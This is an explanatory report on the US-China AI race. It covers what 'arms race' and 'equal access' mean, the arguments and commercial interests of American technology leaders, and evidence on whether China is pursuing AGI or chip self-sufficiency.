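# The US-China AI Race and Whether Equal Access to Advanced AI Can Be Guaranteed

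## What do "AI arms race" and "equal access" mean?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials and company executives often describe the two countries' competition as a race, or an arms race, that the United States has to win. The competition also affects who gets to use the technology. A few companies build the most capable systems, at great expense, and companies and governments now decide who may use them and on what terms. Some people want everyone to have the same systems, while others would limit the strongest ones to approved users or to a few firms and states.

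People on every side of the debate use both terms loosely. "AI race" covers at least three separate competitions, only one of which comes close to what international relations scholars mean by an arms race. "Equal access" can mean anything from being able to use a chatbot to having a vote on what it may do.

### Technical terms

An AI model is a program that learns from data how to carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as more capable ones are released. For this reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report on AI risks, defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

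Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run and alter the model.

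An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly sell hosted access instead, which means the model runs on the developer's computers and users send it requests through an app or from other software over the internet. The developer keeps the weights and can cut users off. Under vetted access, a developer gives a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users it has approved.

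Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. Developers commonly and legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as the American developer Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A competitor can also use distillation to copy a model's abilities without permission. An export control legally bars sending an item to certain countries or people without a government licence. The best-known example in AI is the set of American rules on selling advanced AI chips to China.

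Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI vary, however. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it as AI that performs at or above human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most tasks at the level of the most competent humans. A country could therefore win a race to AGI under one definition but not under the other. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived.

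A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The strongest versions of the race argument depend on the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain such an advantage.

### Three contests under one name

One contest is to build AGI before anyone else does. Its importance depends on the hypothesis that once AI systems can do AI research well, each generation could help build a better one and progress could accelerate sharply. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happened, a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close. Rendall and colleagues describe the resulting belief that the first country to reach AGI could attain global dominance, and they consider that belief dangerous because it pushes both sides to hurry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an argument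 that the contest is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States rather than between two countries.

Armed forces are also competing to put AI into weapons, planning and cyber operations. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, called this an "adoption competition" in a December 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. On that view, the advantage goes to the military whose organisation and habits let it use the technology well. This competition does not require AGI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

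The slowest contest is over the spread of AI through factories, offices, hospitals and the rest of the economy. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and uses the industrial revolution to show how adopting technology late can weaken a country. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent and China 6 percent. Military power then shifted too, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. The analogy has limits, since European countries used conquest as well as machinery, but it shows that a country can gain or lose a great deal in this contest even if nobody wins it at a particular moment.

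Official language tends to treat the three contests as one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Yet a measure that helps in one contest may do little in another. Restricting chip exports, for example, directly affects who can train the next frontier model, but has a much less direct effect on whether a hospital or a shipping company uses last year's model well.

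### What counts as an arms race

Scholars who study war use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". Wallace also required that the countries have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, and that the growth come from the military competition between them rather than from domestic causes.

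According to Wallace, defence spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 or 25. A budget growing at 5 percent a year doubles in about fourteen years, and one growing at 20 percent doubles in less than four. The usual examples are the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces above the normal level.

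AI as a whole does not fit this description. It is a general-purpose technology, and most of the money behind it comes from private firms that are not building weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and found that scholars tend to agree on this point. Hatz adds in a footnote that they accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

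For some years, low military spending on AI was evidence against even that narrower claim. Scharre's 2021 article cited an estimate that the US spent $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In the 2025 interview, Scharre still put the share at roughly 1 percent.

Those figures are already out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics, compared with the $13.4 billion it had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The two categories do not match exactly, but the increase is about fourfold. The budget of one office that tests and buys autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, and the whole defence request, at $1.5 trillion,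 was 42 percent above the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Growth this fast is far above Wallace's threshold.

But it does not settle the question. These were requests, and Congress decides how much to fund. Much of the money would buy drones, which may use little AI. An official who presented the budget justified the drone spending by citing what the military had seen in combat in Ukraine, so rivalry with China may explain less of the growth than Wallace's definition requires.

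An arms race also needs a second country. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. But Business Standard's *The P5 lead the race* found no readily available figure for China comparable to the multi-year spending commitments that other powers have published. Military AI may well be an arms race, but the public spending figures cover only the US side.

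Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The clearest example is speed in battle. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rival comes under pressure to do the same, and both may end up with forces that their leaders cannot easily restrain. This can happen without unusual growth in military budgets.

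A competition that doesn't meet the definition of an arms race can still be dangerous. The 2026 paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that arms races do not reliably cause war, but that they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war between countries that are already rivals, as the United States and China are.

### Five forms of access

Equal access means that people have the same ability to use AI of a given capability, whatever their country, wealth or connections. This definition doesn't specify what "use" involves, and people can access the same model in at least five ways.

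The most familiar form of access is using a public version of a model through an app or a programming interface. The developer hosts the model, usually with safeguards that make it refuse some requests. Hundreds of millions of people have this form of access to at least one model. It is also the easiest to lose, because the developer can change the model, raise the price or close the account, and a government with power over the developer can force it to do so.

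Developers sometimes relax a model's safeguards for users they have vetted, because a refusal that stops a criminal from writing an attack on a computer network can also stop an engineer who defends the network. Two customers using the same underlying model may therefore be able to do quite different things with it.

A person who holds the weights has much more independence. They can run the model offline, keep sensitive data on site, adapt the model to a language its developer neglected, or remove its safeguards. This access is also permanent. Developers can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights they have released, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

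Owning the compute to train or run models is separate from having the weights. Someone who rents compute depends on its owner. Compute also affects how capable a finished model is, because a model can solve harder problems when given more compute to work on them, an effect that Bengio and colleagues list as inference-time scaling. A rich user and a poor user of the same model may therefore not have equally capable AI.

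The last form of access is a say in the rules on what a model refuses, who counts as an approved user, who can be cut off, and whether that person can appeal. A citizen might have a say through a legislature, or a state through an international body. Most users of hosted models have no say beyond choosing another provider.

Having one of these forms of access does not guarantee having the others. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, and a student with a laptop and a bank with its own data centre both download them. They have equal access to the weights, but only the bank can run the model on its own hardware and retrain it on its own records. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, and a computer has to keep most of that in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. That is dozens of times more memory than an ordinary laptop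 has. The student has to pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company can close the student's account. Tse and colleagues make the same point about misuse. They observe that running and adapting the largest open-weight models at the frontier takes substantial compute and technical skill, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The benefits that depend on running the model oneself also go mainly to those actors.

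### Timeline

- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2024: A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommends a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb.
- January 2025: The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases R1, four months after the American company OpenAI released its first reasoning model.
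- July 2025: President Trump declares that America will win the AI race as the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- June 2026: The US government issues an order against Anthropic's models, deciding who may use them.
- November 2026: Z.AI and Concordia AI publish their framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models.

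## What do American technology leaders say about China?

American executives and investors helped shape how Washington talks about an AI race, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule everyone else. Others warn that regulating American companies would hand the lead to China, or describe AI as a weapon the West must own. A few mainly want the rest of the world to buy American technology. Executives also disagree about policy toward China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China, while Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, lobbied President Trump to allow such sales.

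### Whoever is first will rule

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he described superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than their smartest human counterparts, inventing things day and night. He wrote that a country that set them to work on weapons could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

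Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much military advantage such a lead would give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of progress took less than a decade, research would move more than ten times as fast as usual, so a two-year lead would equal at least 20 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's argument that a short lead would bring total dominance depends on that speed-up.

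In his view, nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. A dictator with superintelligence could also stay in power for good, since a robotic army and police force would never join a coup or a revolt.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a wide American lead would make the technology safer to build. He argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that it could control its systems, but a country only two months ahead would not dare. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would expect the other to break it and gain the lead.

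Aschenbrenner's 2024 account of Chinese competition was a forecast. He judged that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". He expected the party would then compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He admitted that he did not know the party's intentions but argued for assuming a full Chinese effort anyway. By May 2026, many of the most influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley treated the race as a fact, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

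Amodei shares the fear of a decisive lead, but his proposals have changed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Allied democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a military strengthened by AI.

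His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026, the week after the World Economic Forum in Davos, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, according to Quartz, and that a serious briefing might call it the gravest national security threat in a century. He still wanted to use AI against autocracies, but he now argued that democracies should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He named four tools that autocracies could use to oppress people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers.

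In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei responded on Anthropic's website that such a ban would not address his main concern, that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States and use them to win "permanent military superiority" or repress its own people. He called the CCP the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry, so whether American businesses used Chinese models was irrelevant. He called instead for an end to chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

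Amodei added that those tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thought this might be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Aschenbrenner had seen little hope of an agreement before one side was clearly ahead.

Amodei has also explained how someone who fears a race can support measures that look like racing. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are evenly matched, it becomes rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, and nothing stops them. He believes keeping chips from China would prevent that situation.

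### China as a reason not to regulate

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a version of the argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called a Chinese victory in the contest for global AI dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He wrote that the Chinese government planned to spread its AI wherever it supplied 5G networks, lent money or offered popular apps. He concluded that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", as long as they did not win rules that shielded them from competitors. He ended by calling for "absolute global dominance" for American and Western AI, with the words "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

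A month later, Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that bringing up China changed his conversations with officials in Washington. An official would start by talking about how much the government hated the technology companies, but would want American companies to succeed once he mentioned China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). Andreessen presented this as people coming to see the larger issue. The anecdote equally fits a lobbyist discovering that one argument works better than others, and he may well have meant both.

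OpenAI applied the argument to a longer list of policies. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan, over the signature of Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. Christopher Lehane wrote that the CCP was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He listed China's advantages and drew a request from each:

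- American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year. These were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so Washington should give American developers relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.
- Chinese developers probably already had the data that copyright law might keep from American ones. The government should therefore protect the right to train models on copyrighted work.
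- An authoritarian state can quickly marshal energy, data and money. The United States should respond by building more data centres and power supply.
- China would press poorer countries to adopt its AI as part of its foreign infrastructure lending, so American policy should promote American systems abroad while keeping them from China.

Lehane also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster because China was pursuing ambitious targets of its own. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found one in every policy proposal. Lehane is probably right that a state law weighs more heavily on a company with offices in that state, but the same is true of tax and privacy laws, and he did not estimate how much the bills would slow anyone down. The copyright claim is stronger because it identifies a specific input that only one side is allowed to use.

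Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, quotes Altman asking the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators of both parties spoke of beating China at the same hearing.

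By 2026 OpenAI was asking for public investment again, this time in the government's own computing. Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress on 26 May that frontier models had become "strategic assets" that shape the balance of global power. He proposed "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and staff for the government to run the most advanced models, and compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the national oil stockpile. Lehane did not name China, only "adversaries" and "malicious actors", and he left out state laws and copyright. OpenAI's message had moved from letting AI companies work freely to making sure the government could run their products on a large scale.

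### A weapon the West must own

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data analysis company that sells software to armed forces, has argued that either the United States owns AI or its adversaries China and Russia do. In Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025), a November interview, he said that either the United States or China would be the dominant player. According to UnHerd, he added that Westerners would have "far fewer rights" if America did not lead, and he named the loss of privacy as the primary risk. Critics of surveillance may find this warning odd, since Palantir's own products help governments combine and search large amounts of data, but Karp would answer that it matters which government holds the tools.

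In 2026 Karp's tone towards China was at first less stark. At Davos in January he said that America and China had each found a different way to make AI work at scale (Fox Business, *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'*). His view of what American companies owe the state had not softened, and in April Palantir published a short manifesto on Silicon Valley's "moral debt" to the United States (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*). In June, while discussing AI's part in the conflict with Iran, Karp told CNBC (2026) that Palantir's Maven platform makes language models "actually lethal and useful on the battlefield". He wanted American soldiers to have a "massively unfair advantage".

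Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, used the language of war more directly. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. The advertisement directed readers to Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, in which Wang described a "new kind of technological arms race". He wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were.

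Wang made five requests in the letter. Four were for more AI workers, federal data that is ready for AI by 2027, cheaper energy, and testing standards that would not hold companies back. The fifth, and most detailed, was about government spending. Wang claimed that China's government spent about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He also wrote that leading companies put about 60 percent of their investment into compute, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms, while the US government put roughly 90 percent into algorithms. He argued that the US government should spend more like the companies. This would have meant a much larger public budget for data, which is Scale AI's business.

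The letter cites no source for the tenfold figure, and comparing government budgets leaves out most of the money in American AI, which comes from private companies that spend far more than Chinese ones. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, raised about $2 billion across all its funding rounds and its stock market listing. Three months after the letter, Wang (2025) gave a more balanced assessment, telling a House committee that China led on data, the United States led on compute, and the two were level on algorithms, which he called a "neck-and-neck race".

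### A race for markets

Huang and David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made his "AI czar", think the United States wins when other countries build on its products. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes everything from chips to finished applications. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Some prominent researchers and executives now expect AGI within a few years, so his claim was premature at best.

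If superintelligence is near and the first to build it will dominate, every advanced chip in China is a risk, but if the contest is for customers, selling chips to China brings in money and keeps Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and Sacks argued that restricting sales would give China more reason to build its own chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang made the dependence argument to Trump in person and persuaded him to lift a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed exports of the H200 in return for a 25 percent fee. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused him of "selling out" national security (Babic and Wong, 2026). Rendall and colleagues see the decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

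Sacks has also used China as a reason to regulate less, as Andreessen does. After DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, Sacks said that it proved how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI.

### How the message reached Washington

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for different policies since 2017. Liu described the findings in Transformer, where Hashim is an editor. The main finding is that companies cited China first to oppose regulation, then to seek military contracts and export controls, and later to seek deregulation and exports.

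China's 2017 AI plan raised alarm in the United States. In 2018, while testifying to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors soon made a similar case for military AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

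In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI developers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was among the officials who laid the groundwork for the chip export controls of October 2022, according to a *WIRED* report cited in the Transformer article.

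After 2022, some of Biden's officials also adopted the ideas about AGI that Aschenbrenner later made popular. Transformer attributes part of this thinking to Schmidt and to research centres with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Meanwhile, Amodei was arguing for stricter chip controls.

The Trump administration continued to treat China as a rival but dropped much of the earlier policy. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the largest AI companies disagreed on how best to thwart China in the comments they submitted before the administration wrote its Action Plan. In the plan, released in July 2025, the White House proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws, buy more AI for government and spread American technology abroad.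 Those proposals match four of the five main subjects in OpenAI's comments, with copyright the exception.

The match suggests influence, but Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, two months before OpenAI wrote, and many of his appointees already favoured lighter rules. Transformer documents their ties to the industry. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior adviser, had worked at Scale AI. Officials with such backgrounds may have needed little persuading. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally.

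Some opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, argued that it would help China. The bill was the first American proposal to require developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" and urging Californians to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Opponents had also raised several other objections, so it is unclear whether the warning about China affected his decision. Six months later Lehane named SB 1047 as an example of the state laws from which OpenAI wanted protection.

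Lobbyists have since put far more money into promoting this message. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 warning about the AI race. The project's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it believes would help China gain AI superiority.

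This history can show who used the argument and what they wanted from it. It is weaker evidence of what the argument achieved, because American officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Liu and colleagues also argue that the story misrepresents the Chinese government's aims, a separate claim that needs evidence from China. Their claim about one of the story's harms is better supported. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

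### Who gains, and whether it matters

Every speaker here has money or business at stake. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was already raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis when the essay appeared. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion and says it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which he wanted the United States to build. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes money from every chip it is allowed to sell in China.

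Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion while Karp was calling for more military AI, and Scale AI won one for $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's model Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has had its own $200 million Pentagon contract, and some critics accuse it of spreading fear to limit competition, The Decoder reports.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that prominent promoters of the AI race narrative stand to benefit directly from it through investments, looser rules and influence. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, reports the same criticism, extended to defence contractors.

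People who profit from a warning have a reason to exaggerate it, but they may still be right, and they may know the subject better than most of their critics. Andreessen invested in AI because he thought it would be important, as an investor with that belief would be expected to do. Transformer accepts that some of the people who promote the race story sincerely believe it.

Amodei has responded to the charge that he wants to protect Anthropic's business. He says a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American companies from competition, and he opposes one. This is a fair reply to the people who had accused Anthropic of wanting that ban. It does less to answer the broader suspicion of self-interest, because the measures he does support, ending chip sales to China and acting against distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

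Officials with no commercial stake in AI have voiced similar worries. The American intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that other powers' progress in AI was challenging the country's economic competitiveness and security advantages. This agreement would be stronger evidence if officials and technology leaders had reached it independently. Industry figures led the 2021 commission, and Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics sometimes have the same funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, as Liu discloses in the article.

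The speakers' commercial interests explain their proposed remedies better than they explain their fear of China. Wang asked for public spending on data, Huang for permission to export, OpenAI for relief from state laws and copyright limits, and Andreessen for freedom to build. Discounting these requests would not settle whether the rival they describe exists. Ó hÉigeartaigh has concluded elsewhere, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

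## Is China in the same race, and would it accept limits?

The Chinese government's published plans for AI are mostly about using it in factories, hospitals and offices. They contain very little about AGI, although several leading Chinese developers say they want to build it. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Americans largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But published plans can leave things out, and Beijing is pushing hard to make the chips it would need to join such a race later. The US and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to slow down, and they have published no signed agreement on AI.

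### What Beijing has planned

The Chinese government set out its main AI programme, AI Plus, in 2025. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the programme aims to build AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. He said Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries. The AI Plus blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Liu pointed out in Transformer, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

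Unlike the AI Plus blueprint, the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. In it the government pledges to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean a versatile tool. A single clause in a long plan is weak evidence either way about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI.

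In the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Scharre uses much the same comparison for the slow contest over adoption. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

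Officials also measure their progress by adoption. In December 2026 the industry ministry announced that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies were using AI in production and that Chinese firms had developed over 400 models of humanoid robot, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry's research priorities were less purely practical and included high-performance chips, basic algorithms, AI modelled on the brain, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. Some researchers see the last two as routes to more general AI.

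A state that wanted AGI quickly would probably concentrate its chips in a few places, because training a frontier model takes many chips working together. China would have more reason to do this than the United States, because its companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an estimate cited in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026). Yet Liu found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise compute. The proposal for an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project came from the commission that advises the US Congress.

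### A national effort on chips

China does have a programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make the country largely self-sufficient in semiconductors. The effort goes back decades, but Chan argues that it became urgent after the first Trump administration cut the technology company Huawei off from its chip manufacturer in Taiwan, and again after the Biden administration's export controls of 2022 and 2023. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Chinese-made chips had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while before 2023 Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more.

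The most telling evidence about Beijing's priorities is that it held up purchases of better chips after Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. No H200 had reportedly reached China by the May 2026 summit, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but security officials feared that buying them would deepen dependence on American technology, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explained in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

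A government that believed AGI was a few years away, and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would take every good chip on offer. Beijing instead gave up immediate computing power to protect a domestic chip industry that may bring benefits later. That choice is better evidence of its beliefs than any planning document, because it required a sacrifice. It doesn't show that Chinese leaders are indifferent to advanced AI, since a country that can make its own chips can start racing whenever it likes, and no foreign government can stop it by withholding supplies.

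### What the companies and the army want

The heads of DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba have said they aim to build AGI, according to Transformer. Their companies have far less money for it than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's figures, whereas Microsoft spent around $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, roughly four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

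Chinese companies devote much of their research to doing more with fewer chips. Many of their models use an architecture called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. DeepSeek has developed a version of attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another, that takes less computation, and Z.AI has adopted it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has found another way to reduce the computation, so that a model can take in up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. Chan sees this work as part of a different race, for efficiency rather than AGI. But he also says that the companies do it largely out of necessity, and a company pursuing AGI with too few chips would do the same work.

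Chinese scientists also disagree more than American ones about what AGI is and how to reach it. Most of the money in Silicon Valley backs the idea that adding compute to language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Their view helps explain why Chinese policy emphasizes embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. It is a priority in the Five-Year Plan and a target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. An American looking for a Chinese AGI project might therefore overlook one built around robots.

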